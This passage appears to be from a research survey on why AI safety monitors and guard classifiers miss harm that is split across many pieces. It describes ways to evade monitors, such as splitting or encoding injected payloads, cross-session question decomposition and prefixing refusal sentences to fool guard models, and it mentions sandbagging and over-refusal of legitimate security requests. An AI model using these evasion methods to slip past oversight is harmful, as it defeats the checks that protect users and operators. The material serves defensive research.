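The clearest test of the limit used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in the data an agent reads. When Hu and Wang split the attacks but left clues in the pieces, the benchmark's own trained detector scored an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 on single pieces, so splitting alone did not defeat it. When they removed the clues, its AUROC fell to about 0.50. On average, it scored harmful pieces at 0.046 and ordinary tool results at 0.049.

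The detector's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 even when it received the pieces joined end to end. A check of whether the pieces could be grouped and ordered into one object scored 1.000. Because the check targets this kind of attack, the perfect score mainly shows that the evidence was in how the pieces fit together. It is a poor guide to how well such a check would work against an attacker who assembles the pieces in some other way.

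In another experiment, a monitor trained only on benign data scored the three pieces together, looking mainly for signs of program code. Its AUROC averaged 0.874 across four ways of packaging the pieces, while a statistical monitor that read single pieces scored between 0.48 and 0.50. So a monitor can find evidence in the assembled text without having seen an attack. But it caught only 25% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, which is far from ready for use. The comparison with single pieces is also weaker than it seems, because each piece contained a stretch of the program, and a simple check for code in single pieces scored 1.000. AgentDojo is therefore better evidence that a strong detector can fail on single pieces.

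### When seeing all the pieces is not enough

In a harder case, the combined pieces contained the program only in encoded form. Hu and Wang ran 50 such attacks against monitors with different views, with each monitor's threshold set to flag about 5% of benign runs.

| What the monitor had | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Single pieces | 0 |
| All the pieces, as written | 0 |
| All the pieces and a set of standard decoders | 0 |
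| All the pieces and a language model's guesses at what they encoded | 6 |
| The full record, read by a ready-made neural detector | 10 |
| All the pieces and the attacker's encoding scheme | 50 |

The language model flagged 76% of the attacks as suspicious, but it also flagged 34% of the benign runs and often guessed at hidden programs where there were none. The last row is a best case, since a real defender would rarely know the encoding scheme in advance. Without a monitor, the attack succeeded in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on which of four models played the agents. Monitors that read one piece at a time did not change those rates, and decoding reduced all of them to zero.

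The monitor that had averaged an AUROC of 0.874 also failed when Hu and Wang tested it on benign runs containing real programs that used the same software libraries as the attack. Its AUROC fell to 0.090, well below the 0.5 expected from chance. It rated the harmless code as more suspicious than the attack about nine times out of ten, because the harmless code looked more like code than the scattered pieces of the attack did. Reversing the monitor's ranking would correct this result but make it fail the earlier test. After decoding, the attack and the harmless code were again perfectly separable.

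The pieces can also form something other than code. A strict version of the monitor scored 0.406 when the harmful payload was a plain-language instruction, compared with 0.956 when it was code. Hu and Wang compared only one payload of each kind, so the exact numbers mean little, but a monitor that looks for program structure isn't designed to detect a harmful sentence. It would also miss the payroll theft, where the pieces form a set of account settings.

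Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The harmful instruction is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The proof depends on cryptographic assumptions, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its models are contrived.

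A monitor that reads an entire run can still miss harm that shows only when runs are compared. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but must not reveal why the user is busy. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another run with the same free slots, the busy slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer is fine by itself, but comparing the runs shows that the offer depends on the secret and therefore leaks information about it. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch no violations of this kind.

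Nine language models were also tested on such cases. Judging one action at a time, eight models blocked none of the 30 cases and the ninth blocked three. When the models could also see a second run that matched the first in everything except the secret, eight caught all 30 cases and one caught 17. The comparison requires that second run, which someone usually has to produce on purpose.

By contrast, a monitor that reads a single run can catch some harmful combinations of steps if it keeps a running total of the right quantity. In another of their tests, an agent shared more of a calendar than its user had agreed to in 22 of 60 runs, even though each step was allowed. With a guard that checked each action against the agent's stated purpose, this still happened in 20 runs. With a guard that added up everything the agent had disclosed, it happened in none, and the guard blocked no harmless runs.

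### How much can many safe answers reveal?

Sometimes the pieces come together where no monitor can see them. A person can ask a chatbot a series of innocent-looking questions and combine the answers at home. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure the harm by how much the answers teach the attacker. Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer to a dangerous question beforehand, and p₁ the probability afterward. The leakage is

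p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

Using natural logarithms, an attacker whose confidence rises from 10% to 90% has gained about 1.98, while one whose confidence rises from 0.1% to 0.9% has gained about 0.02. Confidence rises ninefold in both cases, but the second attacker still knows almost nothing.

Now suppose a provider guarantees that no single answer leaks more than ε on average, even for the worst question and the best-prepared attacker. Glukhov and colleagues prove that

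leakage from k answers ≤ kε + D

where D measures how far the answers depend on one another, given the information the attacker is after. It is zero if they are independent in that sense. The right-hand side is a ceiling, and the true leakage can be much lower, for example if the answers repeat each other. But a provider that wants a guarantee has to plan for the ceiling, so the limit on each answer has to shrink as the number of questions grows.

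As a result, the guarantee greatly reduces the model's usefulness. Glukhov and colleagues describe a defense that returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty answer otherwise, where t is ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak. Suppose the worst answer would leak 0.5, D is zero, and the provider wants to keep the total leak from 100 questions below 1. Each answer may then leak at most 0.01, so t is 2%. Usefulness falls in proportion to t, so the model is 2% as useful as before on every question where the provider applies the defense.

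A more selective method could do better, but under any method that enforces the guarantee, an honest user can learn at most ε from an answer, plus allowances for two kinds of information. The first is information about the user's subject that someone with the dangerous knowledge would still lack, and the second is information that points toward harmless conclusions. A toxicologist would therefore lose far more than someone asking about train times. The provider would also have to know how many questions one attacker has asked, which requires a history for each user and some way to link accounts.

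Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to data privacy. Removing names from a dataset seemed sufficient until researchers identified people from combinations of the remaining details. Differential privacy addresses this by limiting how much any one person's data can affect what a system releases, usually by adding noise. The analogy is helpful, although a slightly noisy statistic can still be useful, unlike an empty answer.

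The attack works while triggering few safety filters. In experiments, a small language model split each dangerous biology or chemistry question into six simpler ones, put those to a larger model, and combined the answers. A guard model had classified all of the original questions as unsafe. Depending on the subject and the attacking model, the safety filters flagged an average of 0.03 to 0.34 interactions per six-question attempt. The attack leaked more information than a standard method of tricking the larger model into answering directly, although the difference could easily have been chance for one of the four combinations of subject and attacking model.

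The number of queries an attacker needs depends on what each reply shows. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, studied attacks that extract hidden instructions, harmful replies or supposedly deleted knowledge from seven models. The attacks took about 1,000 queries when the attacker saw only the answers, about 100 when the attacker also saw the model's scores for possible next words, and a few dozen when the attacker saw its full reasoning.

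### How often do the limits apply?

Hu and Wang's theorem limits what can be detected from a particular view of the pieces, and it is restrictive only when benign and harmful pieces look nearly the same in that view. In real attacks, the harmful pieces often look more suspicious than that. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, split each of 600 harmful goals into five questions worded to sound neutral and put them to eight language models. The models fully or partly refused about 10% of the questions, so some still sounded suspicious. However, a partial refusal can give away something useful, and an attacker can rephrase a refused question.

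Even Hu and Wang's most innocent-looking pieces may have contained traces of harm. In the main series of tests, their statistical monitor had an AUROC of 0.60 on single pieces that read like ordinary sentences. If that is more than noise, the AUROC limit implies a TV of at least 0.1, so each piece would carry some signal that a running score could add up.

A monitor can also miss harm when the evidence is present. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested this with conversations in which an assistant tells a customer a personal detail that should be their own. In the harmful cases, the detail belongs to someone else. If the assistant gives another customer's address, nothing in the conversation reveals the mistake, and the TV is 0. If it gives a blood type as a delivery address, the mistake is obvious, and the TV is 1.

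Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful cases flagged and the share of benign cases not flagged. By the same theorem, it can be at most ½ + ½TV. When the TV was 0, nine language models performed at chance, as the theorem requires. When the TV was 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence to the prompt, which asked whether the detail was of the right kind, raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which were old by the time the paper appeared, so newer models may use more of the evidence.

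It is also hard to be sure that no single piece contains a clue. Two language models had approved all 40 scenarios in an earlier version of Xu's benchmark as impossible to judge from one conversation. But a simple count showed that the wrong detail was the larger or later value in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the conversation. Xu fixed this by choosing at random which of two values was the customer's own, which guarantees that right and wrong values have the same distribution.

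When the limit does apply, a better classifier given the same information doesn't help. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) considers attackers who probe an online service through thousands of separate identities. If the complete traffic has the same distribution with and without an attack, even a monitor with access to all of it can do no better than chance. The defender can then gather new context, such as stronger proof of who is asking and why, or reveal less in each response, or accept some leakage.

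*The Agent Knew* (2026) considers pairs of situations that are identical until the agent encounters a single fact that makes its next action unauthorized. Before that point, every monitor has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, no better than chance, even if it reads the agent's internal activations. The proposed remedy is to look up the fact before the agent acts. In the payroll case, that could mean calling Dana Ortiz on a number already on file to ask whether she has switched banks.

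For the same reason, a second monitor would be worth adding if it brings information that the first one lacks. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that an extra monitor improves a group's ability to tell cases apart only if it separates at least two cases that no existing member separates. Two language models that read the same payroll change may notice different things in it. But if the change is identical in the honest and dishonest cases, more readers will not help, while the bank's record of who owns the new account might.

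## Do safety classifiers judge harm or surface wording?

A classifier can miss visible evidence of harm if it has learned to rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in a dataset without being what makes a case harmful. In a dataset of harmful requests, a shortcut might be a word such as "illegally", a stock phrase, or the length of the text. Such a classifier can do very well on its test set and still be useless against the payroll theft, where every change sounds routine.

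### How training rewards shortcuts

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign requests. The word "illegally" appears in 950 of the harmful ones and in none of the benign ones. Each harmful request also contains several weak signals, such as an odd recipient or an unexplained hurry. A rule that flags every request containing the word classifies 1,950 of the 2,000 requests correctly, or 97.5%. Learning to combine the weak signals could raise accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

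The training method makes that even less likely. In logistic regression, a common way to train a probe, each example changes the classifier's weights in proportion to its remaining error. Once the word has raised a harmful example's score to 99%, that example has one fiftieth of the effect of an example still at 50%. The 950 examples with the word soon contribute almost nothing, which leaves only 50 harmful examples to teach the classifier how weak signals add up, so it becomes a detector of red flags. A test set from the same source won't reveal the problem, because it will contain the word about as often.

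### Probes that learned the dataset

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones using the activations of seven language models at the last token of each request. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets as the training examples, but the results were very different on other test requests.

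| Test requests | Harmful? | Share the probes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, a dataset new to the probes | Yes | 0–31% |
| AdvBench, another new dataset | Yes | 0.4–43% |
| Dolly, a new dataset of ordinary instructions | No | 5–21% |
| Harmful requests rewritten to be harmless | No | 63–92% |
| The same rewrites, rephrased | No | 0–17% |
| Harmless questions with alarming words | No | 40–80% |

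The largest drop in accuracy was for a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which fell from 99.4% on familiar data to 0.0% on HarmBench. Its harmful training examples came from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset and its harmless ones from Alpaca, which consists of instructions. The probe could have separated the two by learning to label questions harmful and instructions harmless, and it would then label a harmful instruction harmless. This explanation is a guess, but the later experiments also point to phrasing as the cause.

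Word counting alone did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which gives each word or short phrase a likelihood ratio and multiplies the ratios as if words were independent. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore enough to score well on the usual test, though the probes may have used more than vocabulary.

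To separate the effect of harm from that of phrasing, one experiment used GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each request while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of the rewrites. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless rewrites, the probes accepted 83% to 100% of them. Both sets of requests were harmless, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

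The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The probes were trained on the original harmful requests, so each rewrite was a near copy of a harmful training example, and no benign example was similarly close. GPT-4o was also told to choose substitutes that sound or look like the original word, which can produce strange sentences. The harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", are a more natural test. They come from XSTest, a public set, and the probes still flagged 40% to 80% of them.

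Changing the probe made little difference. Wang and colleagues tried activations from the first and middle layers, a small neural network in place of a linear classifier, and versions of the models without instruction training. All did well on familiar data and badly on new or rewritten data. (Very long inputs are a separate difficulty for probes, because they dilute the signal.)

### What a failed test proves

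Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models directly whether each request was safe. The models were right on 96.5% to 100% of requests in four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. They could evidently recognize this kind of harm, even though the probes on their activations could not. The problem was therefore in the probes and their training examples, and better examples might improve a probe.

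The published accuracies also combine errors from poor ranking with errors from a badly placed threshold. On a new dataset, a probe might still rank harmful requests above harmless ones but score them all below the threshold for flagging. Lowering the threshold would fix that. It would not have helped the Gemma probe much, because the probe flagged 10% of the harmless Dolly instructions and none of the HarmBench requests. Any threshold low enough to catch the HarmBench requests would flag more than 10% of the Dolly instructions.

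*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme case, in which the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the most predictive words were removed. The paper presents this as evidence that the probes relied on surface cues rather than intent. The probes clearly depended on those words, but random guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5, so a value below 0.10 means the ranking was reversed. Flipping it would give an AUROC above 0.90, which, by the limit in the previous section, requires a total variation distance of at least 0.55 between the two groups of prompts. The prompts therefore still contained plenty of information that distinguished the groups.

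Deleting words from prompts can reverse how a probe ranks harmful and benign prompts. Suppose a probe gives one point for each technical word in a prompt and extra points for alarming ones. If someone deletes the alarming words, the harmful prompts may have fewer technical words left than the benign prompts, and so rank below them. Much of the remaining difference then comes from the deletion itself. Deleting words therefore shows what a probe depended on, but it is a poor way to find out what the model's activations contain.

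*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* used deletion in this more limited way. It tested probes for biased answers, flattery, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. When the researchers filtered out text that revealed the behavior, such as a system prompt or the model's written reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. A written instruction to underperform is good evidence when it is present. But an agent that underperforms for its own reasons would have no such instruction in its prompt, so the score without that text better indicates how well a probe would detect it.

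Matched pairs avoid some of the problems with deletion. *The Illusion of Intent* uses pairs that share vocabulary but differ in intent. "Finish the audit, then delete the log" and "Delete the log, then finish the audit" would be such a pair. A classifier that only counts words has to give both the same score. The paper proposes a remedy, Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains the probe on these pairs so that it has to use differences other than vocabulary. In a small pilot study, it did substantially better than ordinary probes on pairs with the same vocabulary.

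The same idea could apply to scattered harm, but the pairs would have to be whole runs. Each kind of change, such as a new bank account or a shorter log retention period, would have to be equally common in harmful and benign runs, with only the combination differing. A developer would have to build such data on purpose. Even then, removing shortcuts may not be enough. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that guard models depended heavily on particular keywords, and that reducing this dependence did not by itself make them robust. Training also had to encourage the model to use the features the developer wanted.

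### Benchmarks that give away the answer

Some shortcuts come from how researchers assemble a benchmark. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including attacks on AI agents and ordinary text such as company emails. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognizing the dataset. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

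The usual test puts prompts from every dataset in both the training set and the test set. Fomin instead left out one whole dataset at a time, trained a probe on the rest, and tested it on the missing one. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across four models, it dropped by 8 to 16.5 points. An AUROC of 0.912 is still far above chance, so these probes had learned something that carries over to new data. But individual results varied widely. In one left-out dataset, a probe on the Llama model caught 98.9% of the attacks, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

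Fomin then looked for the shortcuts themselves, using a sparse autoencoder. This tool rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. Let w be the weight that the classifier gives to a feature, and w₋ᵢ the weight after training without dataset i. The feature's retention is

r = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i

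A feature with a retention near 1 is useful whichever dataset is missing, while the usefulness of one with a retention near 0 depends on a single dataset. With a cut-off of 0.5, shortcuts made up 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%). This share depends heavily on the cut-off, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7.

Removing all 14 of these shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop on new datasets. Seven standard methods for improving performance on new data also failed to close the gap. In one of them, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one left-out dataset and fell by 34 on another, which suggests that some directions carry information about both the dataset and the harm. Leaving out whole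 datasets measures this problem well, but nobody in these studies used it to solve the problem.

An attack can also leave an obvious trace unrelated to its meaning. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied a model that operates websites by looking at screenshots. They added a banner with a malicious instruction to some screenshots and trained a probe to tell those screenshots from clean ones, which it did with an AUROC of 0.998. Then they replaced the instruction with gibberish of the same length, in the same font, color and position. The probe separated the gibberish from clean screenshots about as well as it had separated the attack, and it could not reliably tell the attack from the gibberish.

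The labels in this experiment marked only whether a banner was present, so the probe detected what it was trained to detect. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, a shorter account of the same experiment, adds that the controls do not prove the probe is insensitive to content. With only 20 test runs, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate ability to tell the banners apart.

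Li and colleagues also hid instructions in the text that the model reads. A simple classifier scored a perfect 1.000 on this test using four numbers: the step, the length of the run, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The probes scored only 0.705 and 0.771. The last of the four numbers reveals the label, since it is zero for every clean prompt. A real monitor would have no clean version to compare with, but the perfect score shows how easily paired test data can reveal its labels. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found a similar confusion in probes that supposedly detect whether a model knows it is being tested. When the researchers partly controlled for format, they found that the probes responded mostly to the layout typical of benchmarks.

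Length is probably the most troublesome shortcut in detecting scattered harm. Hu and Wang examined R-Judge, a benchmark of agent runs labeled safe or unsafe. A classifier given only the length of each run had an AUROC of 0.940, about 96% of the score of a classifier given the full runs. Length alone still gave an AUROC of 0.895 when the test runs came from a task domain outside the training data.

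A monitor that seems to accumulate evidence over a long run may only be measuring the run's length. Such a monitor would flag an honest agent with a lot of work to do and miss a theft that takes six changes. Comparing harmful and benign runs of equal length controls for this. When Hu and Wang did so, the score of the classifier that relied on length fell to 0.500, and that of a monitor that read more of the run fell from 0.775 to 0.671. The second monitor had partly used the content, but less than its first score suggested.

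### Refusal phrases in guard models

Guard models are much larger than probes, but they also learn shortcuts. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the data developers use to train guard models to judge AI responses. One widely used dataset, WildGuardMix, contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. The AI system refuses in 10,651 of them, and all of those refusals are labeled "unharmful". This is probably because developers often get harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful responses from models without such training.

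A response can also begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. To test how classifiers handle this, Feng and colleagues added a sentence such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful responses and left everything else unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences and counted a response if at least one changed the classifier's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

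| Guard model | Harmful responses caught before | Changed to "unharmful" by a refusal sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67% | 38% |
| LlamaGuard3 1B | 64% | 18% |
| LlamaGuard3 8B | 62% | 6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 77% | 9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81% | 6% |

Both columns are shares of the same 282 harmful responses, so the number WildGuard caught fell by more than half. Inserting unrelated sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris", changed its verdict on fewer than 1% of the responses. Where the text was inserted also mattered. On a second test set, a refusal at the end of the response changed LlamaGuard3 1B's verdict on 39% of harmful responses.

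The guard model WildGuard treated a refusal as proof of harmlessness, and it responded to the refusal's meaning more than its surface wording. The fragment "fulfill your request" had no effect, "I cannot" changed 5% of verdicts, and the full apology changed 38%, so the effect grew as the refusal became more complete. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) also links refusals to what monitors detect.

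Better training data may prevent the problem. Another dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 added harmless responses that refuse and also explain a danger or suggest an alternative. For two guard models trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it, refusal sentences changed about 5% of verdicts, only slightly more than unrelated sentences did. These models differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the data may not be the only cause.

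Feng and colleagues also repaired existing guard models by masking, which means finding the parts of each network that produced the shortcut and switching them off. This affected between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they considered. Across seven guard models, a refusal at the start of a response changed an average of 16.4% of verdicts before masking and 3.4% after. Performance on unaltered responses stayed about the same, and the models could still recognize real refusals. But the search needs examples of the shortcut, so someone has to discover each shortcut before masking can remove it.

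### Guard models and general language models

A general language model has seen far more varied text than a guard model, so it may rely less on the patterns of one safety dataset. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared the two using the BELLS benchmark. They asked general models whether each prompt was harmful or benign, and ran commercial and open-source safety products on the same prompts. The table gives detection rates for harmful requests made directly, without any trick.

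| System | Malware and hacking | Fraud and deception | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80% | 87% | 70% |
| Lakera Guard | 90% | 83% | 63% |
| NeMo | 93% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 97% | 100% |

NeMo is a partial exception among the products because it gives a general model, GPT-3.5, an elaborate prompt. The results in the first two rows look worse than they are because LLM Guard and Prompt Guard detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and a direct question about bombs is not a jailbreak. Mariaccia and colleagues reasonably argue that a company needs protection from both kinds of prompt, but the zeros reflect a mismatch between product and test as much as a failure to understand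 harm.

The blog post *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* gives better evidence that classifiers respond to surface wording. Most of the products tested flagged any request inside a jailbreak template, even one for a hot chocolate recipe. Those flags are wrong about whether the request itself is harmful, though a company might still want to know about the user, since someone who puts a harmless request in a jailbreak template is probably testing the system.

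*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 newer systems and found that the gap between guard models and general models has closed on direct requests. Qwen3Guard 8B, a guard model, caught 94.9% of harmful prompts with no false alarms. The best general model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% with 0.3% false alarms, and the difference was not statistically significant. So a guard model can judge obvious harm as well as a much larger general model, and it is usually faster.

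Specialized detectors still flagged harmless requests inside jailbreak templates more often than general models did, with median false positive rates of 50.4% and 14.2%. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. Newer and larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms but did not catch more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, caught about the same share of attacks as Sonnet 4.5 but flagged 14.4% of harmless requests, down from 25.6%.

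General models also miss some kinds of attack. When harmful words appeared as pictures made of keyboard characters, their median detection rate was 10.1%, compared with 43.1% for the specialized detectors. On prompt injection, the best specialized detectors caught more than 92% of attacks and the best general model caught 69%, but the general models had been asked about harm, with no mention of injection.

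The wording of that question can matter more than the type of system. Fomin tested several monitors on indirect attacks, meaning prompt injection through material such as emails. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of them, LlamaGuard 27%, and Llama 3.1 8B, asked to act as a judge, 7%. LlamaGuard caught 97% of directly harmful requests, so its low figure may again reflect the task it was built for. The judge's 7% depended on the prompt. In a further test on indirect attacks, four versions of the prompt gave detection rates from 11% to 93%, with false positive rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. Probes are not always the weakest option. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations caught 53% of the indirect attacks with a false positive rate of 3.7%, even when its training data left out the dataset being tested.

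Waibl and colleagues found a shortcut in their own benchmark. A small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97% in the first round, suspiciously far ahead of the rest. Another Mistral model had written part of the test data, and the small model was apparently detecting traces of its style. After the researchers paraphrased those prompts, the small model's score dropped to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. Both versions of BELLS use only single prompts or single exchanges, and the direct requests in BELLS-O are all clearly harmful or clearly benign. High scores on either version therefore don't show that a model could connect six payroll changes.

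Even capable general models can react to a request's wording rather than its purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined 2,390 real requests from a student network-defense competition. Language models refused legitimate requests containing security terms 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. They refused more often when told that the user had permission. However, a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the model judges the request harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response to a prompt disagreed with its own label for that prompt in about 30% of cases, and Mistral Large's did in more than half. A model that refuses a harmless request because of one word might still label it correctly if asked to classify it.

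## Can people and models combine weak evidence when all of it is in view?

A monitor can read all six payroll changes and still fail to combine them correctly. Psychologists have studied this skill since the 1960s by giving people all the evidence for a question with a known answer. Researchers now do the same with language models.

### People and simple formulas

The psychologist Ward Edwards described the classic experiment in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968). One bag contains 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favor of the mostly red bag, and each blue chip cancels one red chip. The four remaining red chips give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the probability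 that the bag is the mostly red one is 97%. Most people estimate between 70% and 80%. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should.

Irrelevant details weaken people's conclusions further. In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley asked people how likely it was that a social worker's client had abused a child. A disturbing detail about the client raised the estimates, but adding an irrelevant one, such as that he repaired cars in his spare time, lowered them again. An irrelevant detail should leave the odds unchanged, so the participants seem to have averaged the details instead of multiplying their likelihood ratios. Part of the effect may be reasonable, because people usually assume that others mention details for a reason.

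Simple formulas often combine weak evidence better than people do. In one example from Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), 80 judges predicted the grades of 90 graduate students from ten facts about each, such as test scores and ratings by classmates. On average, their predictions correlated 0.33 with the actual grades. A formula that gave all ten facts equal weight reached 0.60. Even formulas fitted to imitate the judges reached 0.50, probably because they applied the judges' own weights more consistently than the judges did. The gap was smaller when clinical psychologists used a personality test to distinguish neurosis from psychosis, with 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.34 for equal weights.

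Dawes's results support using a running score rather than an overall impression if someone already knows whether each fact is evidence for or against harm. But in conjunctive harm, no single fact is evidence either way.

### Do language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested models as travel assistants in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026). In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a fixed but hidden preference about each, so every choice is weak evidence about all four. An ideal assistant starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates it by Bayes' rule after every choice. Ordinary language models improved little after the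 first round.

Qiu and colleagues then trained one version of the models on the user's actual choices and another on the recommendations of the ideal Bayesian assistant. The second version did better, although the Bayesian assistant is sometimes wrong. In the early rounds nobody can know what the user wants, so the assistant's guesses show what the evidence supports so far, which the user's actual choices can't show.

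*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the same models more closely, mainly versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the ideal assistant in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers and about a third, or chance level, for the untrained model. This measure favors the first version because it had learned to copy the ideal assistant, but its errors were also more sensible. When it missed the ideal choice, it gave an average probability of 52% to the second-best flight and 17% to the worst, compared with 48% and 26% for the version trained on correct answers.

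Both trained versions answered just as well when the evidence came in a different order, which should not matter under Bayes' rule, and when one of the user's choices was random. Both did worse when three choices were random.

A model can also hold a sensible belief and fail to use it. Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to estimate each model's beliefs about the user, then calculated the best recommendation given those beliefs. The version trained on Bayesian recommendations did about as well as its beliefs allowed, while the version trained on correct answers did worse than its beliefs allowed. When the researchers transplanted beliefs from the first version into the second, the second's recommendations improved but were still worse than the first's.

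### Belief errors and decision errors in newer models

Gemma 2 dates from 2024. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and separated errors of belief from errors of decision. Let p be the true probability given the evidence and L(a, p) the expected cost of action a. Let a* be the best action, â the action that the model takes, and b the action that would be best if the probability the model reports were correct. Then

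L(â, p) − L(a*, p) = [L(b, p) − L(a*, p)] + [L(â, p) − L(b, p)]

The first bracket is the loss from a wrong belief, and the second is the loss from not acting on the belief. Suppose the payroll evidence implies a 29% chance of theft, and the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a missed theft. The expected loss is 0.71 for raising the alarm and 2.61 for staying silent, so a monitor that stays silent loses an extra 1.90. If the monitor reported 5%, that loss comes from its belief, because silence would be the right choice at 5%, and if it reported 29%, the loss comes from its decision.

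In each test question, the model saw a table of past cases with zero, one, three or five yes-or-no cues and had to judge a new case. The true probability depended only on how many cues were present. With zero or one cue, all the leading models made perfect estimates and decisions when they could reason before answering. Errors appeared at three cues and grew at five, and most were errors in estimating the probability.

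Some of those errors may have arisen because the question did not say that only the number of cues mattered, rather than from a failure to combine evidence. With five cues, the table had 50 past cases in which exactly two were present, but those two could be any of ten pairs. A model that did not assume all pairs were equivalent might use only the five or so cases with the same pair as the new one, which would give a much noisier estimate. The belief errors shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the answers against a rule based on which cues were present.

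Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made poor decisions even with zero or one cue. Even when the researchers told it the probability, it chose the action that probability implied only 87% to 90% of the time. With a medium amount of reasoning, it chose reliably. A company that turns off a monitor's reasoning to save money may therefore bring this weakness back.

Models that learned to report accurate probabilities did not always make better decisions, and models that learned to make good decisions did so without reporting more accurate probabilities. So a monitor that raises the right alarms may still report scores that are too inaccurate to add up safely.

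### Finding and combining in long inputs

The flight and cue puzzles are short, while an agent's run can fill hundreds of pages. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find a relevant sentence in a long text when that sentence shares no important words with the question. For example, the text might contain "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Searching for "Dresden" finds nothing, so the model has to connect the opera house with the city.

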